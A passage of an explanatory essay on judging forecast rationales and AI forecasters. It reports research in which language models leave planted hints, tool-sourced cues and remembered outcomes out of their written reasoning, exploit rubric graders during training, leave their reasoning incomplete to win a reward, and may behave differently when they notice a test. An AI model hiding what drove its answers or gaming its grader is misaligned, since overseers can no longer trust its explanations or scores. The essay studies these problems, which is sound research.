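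According to HSToday, the programme defines strong reasoning as reasoning that "logically substantiates" the judgment. An argument can meet this standard and still lead to a wrong forecast. IARPA planned independent tests of whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports, but its public description includes no results. Those tests could show that the comments help writers without showing that the resulting judgments are more accurate.

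The CIA has similar plans. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI tools to "compare drafts against tradecraft standards" in the coming years. Software can apply a rating scale more consistently than a tired human reader. But the human raters who tested ODNI's scale complained that it encouraged box-ticking, and an AI writer with access to an AI grader could do this in seconds.

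Cybersecurity offers a more developed example, because companies have teams that investigate security alerts and write reports on them. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built MESSALA, a system that grades these reports. They used 13 published guidelines to identify eleven items that a report should cover. They then interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a report good in practice, stopping when the last interview produced no new themes. A language model uses the resulting checklist to score reports and suggest improvements.

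MESSALA's grades were closer to the views of veteran practitioners than those of earlier LLM-based graders, and Okada and colleagues found its comments more specific and easier to understand. This approach should produce a better checklist than one a developer invents alone. But the standard is again expert opinion, and the checklist's first criterion combines the clarity of the main conclusion with its persuasiveness, even though a persuasive report can blame the wrong machine. Later investigation often reveals what caused an alert, so security teams could test for this problem by comparing the scores of old reports with the findings.

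### Biases in the judge

An AI judge that agrees with people may share their biases, such as the preference for long rationales that readers showed in the ACE tournament. Prophet Arena's comparison with human raters can't show whether its judge has this preference, because raters who share it would make the same mistake. Researchers could test for it directly by adding sentences with no new information to some rationales and checking whether the judge's marks rise.

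When a judge compares two rationales, it may favour whichever comes first. Researchers can detect this by showing each pair in both orders and checking whether the judge picks the same rationale both times. Prophet Arena avoids the problem by having its judge grade one rationale at a time.

The judge may also be biased towards text from its own model family. Claude Sonnet 4 marked its own rationales along with those of ten other models or settings, and its own ranked eighth. It came seventh of the eleven on Brier score, so favouritism is not obvious, but a neutral judge might have ranked its rationales ninth or tenth. Researchers could check this by comparing the judge's marks with the human marks for each model separately. If the judge's marks were higher than the human marks only for Claude, that would be evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues publish the comparison only for all models together.

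Graders also differ in strictness, as GPT-5.5 and the process reward models did in the science and logic test. If the ministry sent back every rationale its grader objected to, the number sent back could depend on which grader it used.

Knowing the answer can also bias a judge. When AI models graded flawed maths solutions with correct final answers, they often excused the flaws because the answer matched their own. A judge of forecasts might be lenient towards a rationale whose probability is close to the market price or to the judge's own estimate. On short-term questions, this leniency could make its marks look more valid, because the market price is usually a good guide to the outcome. The ministry has no market price for a pandemic before 2041, so the judge would be comparing the forecast with its own guess.

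### When every rationale looks the same

In its standard prompt, Prophet Arena asks each model to explain how it weighed the information and which uncertainties it considered. If a grader gives a mark for mentioning uncertainty, that mark mostly measures whether the model followed the instruction.

A simple formula shows how much signal disappears. Let *p* be the share of rationales that cite a base rate, *d* the difference in average Brier score between those that do and those that don't, and *s* the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation between citing a base rate and accuracy is then

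*r* = *d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / *s*.

Suppose forecasts that come with a base rate score better by 0.05 on average, and the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Share of rationales that cite a base rate | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| 19% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 98% | 0.03 |
| 100% | None can exist |

The first row uses the share of ACE rationales that contained statistical reasoning. At 98%, a study would need about thirteen times as many forecasts as at 50% to detect the same difference. The difference would probably also be smaller, because citing a base rate is a sign of care only if careless forecasters don't do it, and a prompt that makes every model cite one removes that distinction. The few rationales without a base rate may then be about questions for which none exists.

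Some of Prophet Arena's marks already vary little between strong models. For sources, five of the eleven models average between 3.69 and 3.71, although their Brier scores range from 0.184 to 0.193. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models have reached a ceiling in handling sources. Rationales by the same model may still differ, which averages can't show.

The benchmark also provides evidence that better-organised explanations don't necessarily come with better forecasts. To obtain rationales for grading, the researchers used a special prompt that made the models set out their reasoning more explicitly. No model's Brier score differed significantly from its score with the standard prompt. The largest changes were for Grok 4, which improved by 0.019, and Llama 4 Scout, which worsened by 0.014. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary. A grader that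 rewards structure could therefore prefer the explanations from the special prompt even though the forecasts are about equally accurate.

Human readers face the same difficulty. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI systems imitate human reasoning with confident language and structured arguments, and may steer analysts towards the most common interpretation. The essay argues this without measuring it, but if it is right, rationales will become more alike in their conclusions as well as their form.

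A grader can recover some of the signal by checking how a rationale uses a base rate instead of whether it has one. For the ministry's forecast, it could check which pandemics the AI system counted, whether 30% follows from that count, and what evidence supports the drop to 12%. Two rationales that both mention base rates may differ greatly on these points.

The grader also has to judge how much weight a base rate deserves on the question at hand. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) compared simple automatic forecasters on questions from ForecastBench. One counted how often a data series had risen in the past over periods as long as the one in the question. Another took the median of five forecasts based on different kinds of evidence and moved it further from 50%. The historical method had the better Brier score on 196 questions from FRED, a US economic database (0.229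 against 0.256), but the worse one on 190 questions from DBnomics, another collection of statistics (0.247 against 0.233). A grader using a rubric that always favoured the historical method would therefore have preferred the worse forecaster on the DBnomics questions.

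## Is the reasoning an AI writes down the reasoning behind its answer?

A grader can check the health ministry's three-step argument for 12% without knowing how the AI system arrived at that number. The count of past pandemics is right or wrong regardless of who made it, and so is the calculation that turns it into 30%. The system may have settled on 12% before writing the argument, or copied the number from a forecasting website. The ministry can still adopt the argument if it is good.

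It is different if the ministry wants to predict what the system will do next. The system's stated reason for going below 30% is faster vaccines, so the ministry may expect it to raise its estimate if vaccine production fails, or to weigh vaccines sensibly in a forecast about influenza. Both expectations depend on faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If the 12% came from a website instead, the system may do badly on a question that no website answers.

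A grade given to an AI's written rationale can have criterion validity, meaning it predicts whether the answer is right, even if the rationale is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the AI reached the answer. For example, a system that knows a lot about disease may forecast well and also write good arguments for its forecasts after making them.

### Planting a hint

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The usual way to test its faithfulness is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers 12%, then gets the same question with a remark that the minister expects 25%, and answers 24%. If the new reasoning discusses only viruses and vaccines, it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

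*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that hints could sway language models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained to reason at length still mentioned such hints more often than other models did, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

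Young repeated the test with 498 multiple-choice questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint from 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers.

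The ministry may see only the explanation in the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude and final answers are shorter, but a grader who reads only the final answer would probably miss most of these acknowledgments.

Forecasting systems also get much of their information from searches and documents instead of the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open-weight models clues to a person's political or other preferences, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. They then asked for a view on an issue such as a county vote on resettling refugees.

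When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model had written in its reasoning that it decided to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. If the ministry's system comes across an email in which the minister argues for the vaccine plant, the email could affect the forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

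Instructions did not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The difference between tools and user messages in how often their influence went unstated shrank for seven models and grew for four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because unstated influence from user messages became more common.

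A hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions one planted influence on its answer, so a model can pass while leaving out other influences. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task.

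*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on puzzles that required following a chain of invented facts. For example, if the captain of Zorb is Mip and the teacher of Mip is Dax, then the teacher of Zorb's captain is Dax. When the researchers replaced one name in the model's reasoning with another, the final answer changed to match in 88.2% of cases.

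The model may have just continued from the altered text, even if its original answer had not depended on that step. To test this, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run that had reached a different name. The answer changed to match in only 76.9% of cases. Editing the text overstated faithfulness most on the easiest puzzles, by 20 percentage points.

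An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse on the internal test. Its answers depended on the written step 68% of the time on two-step puzzles but only 30% of the time on six-step ones. These are small models doing artificial lookups, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that weighs news reports.

An edit to the written reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged is also hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or altering a single step usually had no meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Similarly, a person with two good reasons for a forecast wouldn't change it after losing one.

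### Evidence that moves a forecast but not the rationale

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested faithfulness on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built for forecasting. They removed news articles from its prompt one at a time. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to reflect it. Across all removals, the correlation between the size of the change in the forecast and the size of the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

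The model did much better when the researchers inserted a fabricated article, hiding its influence only 2.9% of the time. A reader could therefore usually tell that the model had used a striking new report, but not which ordinary reports mattered most.

The researchers also required a larger version of the model to answer before doing any reasoning. It mostly gave the same answer as it would have after reasoning, with similar confidence, although reasoning improved accuracy a little. The model had already read the articles, so its early answers weren't necessarily careless. But much of the reasoning seems to explain a forecast that the model had already made.

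A forecast can come from memory even when the reasoning looks like honest analysis. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about events that had already happened and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The models still did much better on events their training data could have covered than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

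The later events might just have been harder to predict, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past the events, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended before them. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek.

A process grader would have noticed little. With the same instruction, 98.8% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no forbidden information, and 99.4% was logically consistent. Both figures were slightly higher than the other models', yet the reasoning models benefited more from remembered outcomes. The ministry's question has no outcome for a model to remember, but a number from a report the model doesn't mention could influence the forecast in the same way.

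### People also explain themselves afterwards

Human rationales can be unfaithful too. Most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned disapproved of a bias they had just shown, and some analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reached conclusions that did not match their own working. These examples are a reason not to treat a human rationale as a record of how the forecaster reached the number, though they don't provide a rate to compare with Young's percentages.

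AI systems are easier to test than people, because researchers can run a model a hundred times with and without a certain article, while a person who has read the article can't forget it. But if thousands of people use the same model, an influence missing from its written reasoning can affect all their forecasts at once.

### When the grade becomes the target

Developers can also train a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns whatever raises the score, including ways to exploit the grader's mistakes. Overoptimisation means continuing to train on a stand-in for quality, such as this score, after quality has stopped improving.

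At first, the grade and the quality of the answers usually rise together, because writing better answers is an easy way to score higher. Later, quality falls while the grade keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring this pattern in 2023 for graders that had learned what to reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with written rubrics.

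Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on other medical questions and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers too. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later fell to about 28%, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but if it were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout rather than falling as training went on.

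A better grader solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak grader with a strong one and checked both against three leading models. When the weak grader gave credit for a medical criterion that an answer had previously failed, all three models rejected the credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% of the time by the end. With the strong grader, all three rejected such credit between 15% and 21% of the time throughout training.

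Even so, the model trained with the strong grader got worse in other ways. Judges preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

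The rubric may explain this, since about 90% of its weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how well the grader can tell the best answers apart, because the model soon stops producing bad ones. This is discouraging for the use of Explanation Quality Markers in training, since they identified weak forecasts but hardly distinguished average ones from excellent ones. A developer who used the markers to train a forecaster might eliminate its worst rationales and then gain little from further training.

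Several remedies help. Yang, Guo and colleagues ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no trick would work every time. When they ignored about half of the criteria, the science score ended at about 53% instead of 46%, still far below its peak of nearly 70%. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), researchers gave the rubric score less weight in training when it seemed unreliable. The rubric score fell from 0.564 to 0.549, but an independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317.

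Both teams needed an independent judge to tell whether the remedy had worked. For forecasts due within months, a developer can use the outcomes to check this. For fifteen-year forecasts, a developer could use a stronger AI as the judge, but it wouldn't know the outcomes either.

### Rewarding accuracy

A developer who wants a model to forecast well can reward it for accuracy. In one procedure, described in *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model writes four forecasts for each question. Once the outcome is known, each forecast gets a log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. Training then favours the forecasts that scored above the average of the four.

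Suppose the four forecasts are 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.92, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.36, which average −0.62, so training favours the 60% and 70% forecasts. If the true probability was 40%, training has favoured the wrong ones. Such mistakes cancel out only over many questions.

The main argument for training on outcomes is that honest forecasting earns the highest reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that this remains true when the developer adds a penalty for badly formatted answers, because a model can fix its format without changing its forecast. The proof assumes that no information about the outcome has leaked to the model. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on outcomes had improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. In one case, a 14-billion-parameter model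 improved from 0.214 to 0.197, about the level of OpenAI's o1.

But outcomes are slow to arrive, and they are weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. A model is very unlikely to guess the answer to a hard maths problem, but even a bad argument often leads to the right answer on a yes-or-no question. Lee and colleagues also warn that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Xu and colleagues add that rewarding a model for a single outcome may teach it to write rationales that explain what happened instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

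The written reasoning can also deteriorate during training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that was at first rewarded only for correct, properly formatted predictions. The model learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers had to train it on examples of good reasoning before using the reward. Incomplete reasoning would matter to a ministry that wants to check the argument behind a forecast, even if the forecast were accurate.

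### Adding a reward for reasoning

In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed rewarding models for more than accuracy, such as for reasoning consistently and answering related questions. The model would then get feedback on its argument as well as on a single noisy outcome.

The extra reward can conflict with honest forecasting if it depends on the probability. Suppose a developer rewards a model with the negative of its Brier score plus 0.2 times a grade between 0 and 1. The grader takes off 0.01 for every percentage point between the forecast and the base rate in the rationale. If the base rate is 30% and the true probability is 12%, the part of the expected reward that depends on a forecast *p* below 30% is

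−(*p* − 0.12)² − 0.2(0.30 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is 0.22, so the model does best by reporting 22%, even if it has correctly estimated the probability at 12%. A grade that ignored the probability would avoid this distortion but might only change how the model writes. The accountability experiment with human forecasters raised the same risk.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), Chai, Liao and colleagues went further than the 2025 proposal by training a forecaster on reasoning grades alone. Their model, based on Qwen3.6, searches the web in stages. After each stage, it writes notes on its evidence and current probabilities, then clears everything else from its working memory. An AI judge that isn't shown the outcome scores every stage on the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. A serious violation, such as inventing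 a fact, makes the score −1 regardless of the other marks.

The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions. PPO and GRPO are two common training algorithms. Some of the Polymarket figures were calculated from the market's score of 0.134 and the gap between it and the model's score.

| | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no notes | 0.198 | 0.221 |
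| Trained on grades with PPO, no notes | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Trained on grades with GRPO, no notes | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Taught to take notes, not trained on grades | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then trained on grades with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then trained on grades with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The improvement from 0.192 to 0.151 is large and is the best evidence so far that training on reasoning grades can make forecasts more accurate. But the same grades helped much less with GRPO, and PPO without the notes made the Polymarket forecasts worse. The improvement from 0.162 to 0.147 on Polymarket could be luck, because detecting a difference that small takes several hundred questions.

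The main results also don't include a version of the model trained on outcomes, so they can't show which reward works better. Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage makes training less noisy without changing what the model learns on average. But the proof assumes that the grades match the outcome rewards on average, which is the main uncertainty about process grading.

One of the researchers' own findings makes the success harder to explain. Before training the model, they examined 150 attempts by leading AI systems to answer 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence, were correct about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes don't reveal bad reasoning. The finding could equally mean that the errors had little effect on accuracy. If so, it is unclear why training a model to avoid them would help. Thirty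 outcomes are too few to determine which explanation is right.

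## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to long-term ones?

The studies that link features of a rationale to accuracy used questions that resolved within weeks or months. If the health ministry uses those features to grade a fifteen-year forecast, it assumes that they indicate good judgment over decades as well as months. Everyone who grades long-term judgments relies on the same assumption.

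Short-term accuracy might not carry over because the distant future is less predictable. If the next pandemic depends on an accident in 2038 that nobody can foresee, careful forecasters will do little better than careless ones, and the ministry will learn almost nothing from a grade. Distant questions may also need different skills. Following the news helps forecast next month's interest-rate decision, but a fifteen-year forecast may depend more on knowing how vaccines develop. More seriously, good short-term habits, such as expecting little to change, could mislead over long periods, and a grader who rewards them might prefer the worse of two fifteen-year forecasts.

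Two encouraging correlations would not rule this out. Say that a grade correlates with short-term accuracy at 0.5, and that short-term accuracy correlates with long-term accuracy at 0.5. If short-term accuracy is the only link between the grade and long-term accuracy, those two correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Without that condition, the correlation could be anything from −0.5 to 1. For any two correlations *a* and *b*, the limits are

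*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Suppose the grades given to an AI's reasoning have a correlation of *a* with short-term accuracy, and short-term accuracy has a correlation of *b* with long-term accuracy. If both correlations are positive, the grades are guaranteed to correlate positively with long-term accuracy only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If *a* is 0.5, *b* must be more than 0.87.

### Skill persists over months and years

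Forecasting skill is clearly real over short periods. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". Forecasters' past accuracy also predicted their later accuracy better than Explanation Quality Markers did.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, each lasting six to eight months. Participants took tests of intelligence, thinking style and knowledge before they began forecasting. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and such tests were useful while few questions had resolved. As more resolved, past accuracy became the better predictor. Earlier studies of this kind had used only the most popular questions, but this one included every question, so its result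 doesn't depend on the popular ones alone.

The researchers also had to allow for timing. On questions that stayed open for at least twelve weeks, average accuracy rose steadily as the end approached, so somebody who forecasts late can look more skilled than somebody who forecasts early. They built on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version for right-or-wrong questions, the probability that a person answers correctly is

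1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the person's skill, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. When *a* is 1, a person whose skill exceeds the difficulty by one unit has a 73% chance of being right. When *a* is 0.1, the chance is 52%.

This formula can represent three ways that short-term skill might fail to carry over to fifteen-year questions. If the future becomes unpredictable, *a* shrinks towards zero. If long-term questions require different skills, *θ* measures the wrong trait. If habits that help on short-term questions mislead on long-term ones, *a* is negative, and people with more short-term skill do worse. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated their models on questions that resolved within a season, so their results can't show whether any of this happens over longer periods.

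### Intelligence forecasts up to a year ahead

Professional analysts also forecast well, at least over moderate periods. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from reports that one intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts established what happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the overall frequency of events.

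The analysts' judgments of which events were more likely explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political forecasters' judgments explained about 20%, but on different questions. The analysts were also underconfident, which is unusual for experts.

The main analysis left out forecasts with vague words such as "could", about 16% of the total. Treating each of these as a 50% forecast worsened the Brier score only to 0.097. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), extracted 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words precise enough to convert into probabilities. These were accurate too. The reports' most authoritative judgments were as accurate as the rest, which is evidence against the suspicion that the analysts did well by choosing easy topics.

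However, the "strategic" forecasts in the 2014 study extended at most about a year ahead. The study divided them into those that resolved within six months and those that took longer, and accuracy didn't differ noticeably between the two groups. This is good evidence that skilled analysts can forecast about a year ahead, but it doesn't cover the other fourteen years the ministry asked about. The study also found that senior analysts did better than junior ones, but it didn't compare well-argued reports with badly argued ones.

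Forecasts over ten years or more have a weaker record. *MIT Technology Review* once named 40 technologies as coming breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales ten to fifteen years later. That threshold is demanding, and the list gave no probabilities to score. By a different standard, more than 40% of the technology predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 came true.

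### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best long-range evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and could score only in 2022 (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*). Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance.

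Fifteen of the 47 people were classed as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 34 as experts on borders. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate method always predicts the actual frequency of the events in that period, which nobody could have known at the time.

| | Predict no change | Predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
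| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

How long expertise kept helping depended on the subject. On nuclear weapons, it still helped at 25 years. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened over that period and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference even at five years. The researchers suggest this is because building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, whereas political science is less help in predicting when borders will move.

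Scores got worse over longer periods, but that may not reflect a loss of skill. More events happen in 25 years than in five, which also worsens the base-rate method's score. The border forecasters beat that method by 0.03 at five years, 0.04 at ten and 0.02 at 25. The nuclear experts did no better than it at five years, but beat it by 0.06 at ten and 0.05 at 25. These differences come from rounded figures, but they suggest that skill declined slowly, if at all.

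The 25-year result is less impressive than it looks, because the forecasts were cumulative. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, one year after the second group made its forecasts, and this counted as a success at all three horizons. India also tested in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. No nuclear declaration in the study came more than 18 years after the forecast, so the correct forecast for the remaining years was that there would be no more.

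The whole nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as independent data points, although many concern the same country, so its p-value (below .001) overstates the evidence.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts still did better when only the three countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases. This is their reply to another possible objection, that the experts just ruled out unlikely countries such as Sweden and Brazil. The experts also gave lower probabilities than the non-experts to countries that did not go nuclear, which suggests that they did not do well on those three just by exaggerating every risk.

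In a 1997 rationale, one expert named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about and added that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away", which was right, as it took nine. The researchers picked this example because it came true, so it can't show that a grader in 1997 would have recognised the rationale as sound. They suggest four questions whose answers might reproduce the experts' forecasts. These are whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is under threat, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. A grader could check whether a rationale addresses all four, but nobody has tested whether such grades predict accuracy.

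### Does it help to reason correctly about time?

Long-range forecasts can also be checked for consistency with short-range ones. If an event has a steady and independent chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. An annual risk of 1% becomes 63% over a century. If the ministry's AI system forecasts a 10% chance of a pandemic in the next five years and a 12% chance in the next fifteen, the second figure would need an explanation, such as an expected improvement in vaccines, because a steady risk implies 27%.

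People in the 1988 and 1997 studies followed this rule more closely than simple addition, but they tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the nuclear experts were more logical and more accurate, but their evidence is mixed. Among people who saw some risk in the first five years, the experts came closest to the rule. Overall, though, expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed it (p = .31).

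### When quiet years reward complacency

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| By | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened before 2022, so the experts' lower estimates earned better scores. If one had happened between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Their good record therefore depends on a single outcome. It also gives no guidance about 2047 or 2097, because the two groups' estimates for those years are almost the same.

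A forecasting record can easily mislead. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% every year while another says zero. The forecaster who says zero gets the better Brier score in any year without a disaster, and so has a 90% chance of being ahead after ten years and a 78% chance after 25. Anyone who studied the record to learn what good forecasters do would probably conclude that they ignore the risk.

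Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that forecasters who do well in ordinary times have adapted to those conditions, which would leave them more exposed to rare, extreme events. They recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophic risks because it penalises forecasters far more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. That would discourage complacency, but a log score can't penalise anyone for underestimating a disaster until it occurs.

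### AI forecasts at different horizons

Tests that compare AI forecasts at different horizons cover much shorter periods. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues grouped forecasts by how long before resolution the models made them, and the shortest group covered the last three hours. Both the models and the betting market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them close to resolution because its prices reflected breaking news faster. The researchers think the early advantage shows that models can draw on broad knowledge when there is little news. Early prices may also be easier to beat if few people have traded yet.

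Economic forecasts show the opposite pattern. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination* (2025) used language models to combine experts' answers to a European Central Bank survey. The combined forecasts of growth and unemployment one year ahead were significantly more accurate than a simple average of the experts' forecasts. At two years ahead, the advantage was smaller and often not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the experts' own two-year forecasts, which were poor and gave the models little useful information. If they are right, better reasoning about weak evidence soon stops improving accuracy.

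Forecasting accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as how far ahead it looks. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave models news articles about events after their training data ended, which improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or departed from the question's definitions. A rubric that rewards using current news would therefore favour worse forecasts in some subjects, even on short-term questions.

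These tests all cover far less than fifteen years. Researchers can instead test today's models on older events, but the models' training data may include the outcomes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. Participants wrote rationales, worked in teams and could win money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

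Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that people look for support for what they already believe when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. Two patterns support this view. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern is ambiguous, though, because anyone who sincerely believes the danger lies decades away would forecast the same way.

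The discussion may also have been too limited to change minds. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered that notes were written hastily and replies took more than a week. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

The estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower if it asked for odds instead of a percentage. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this.

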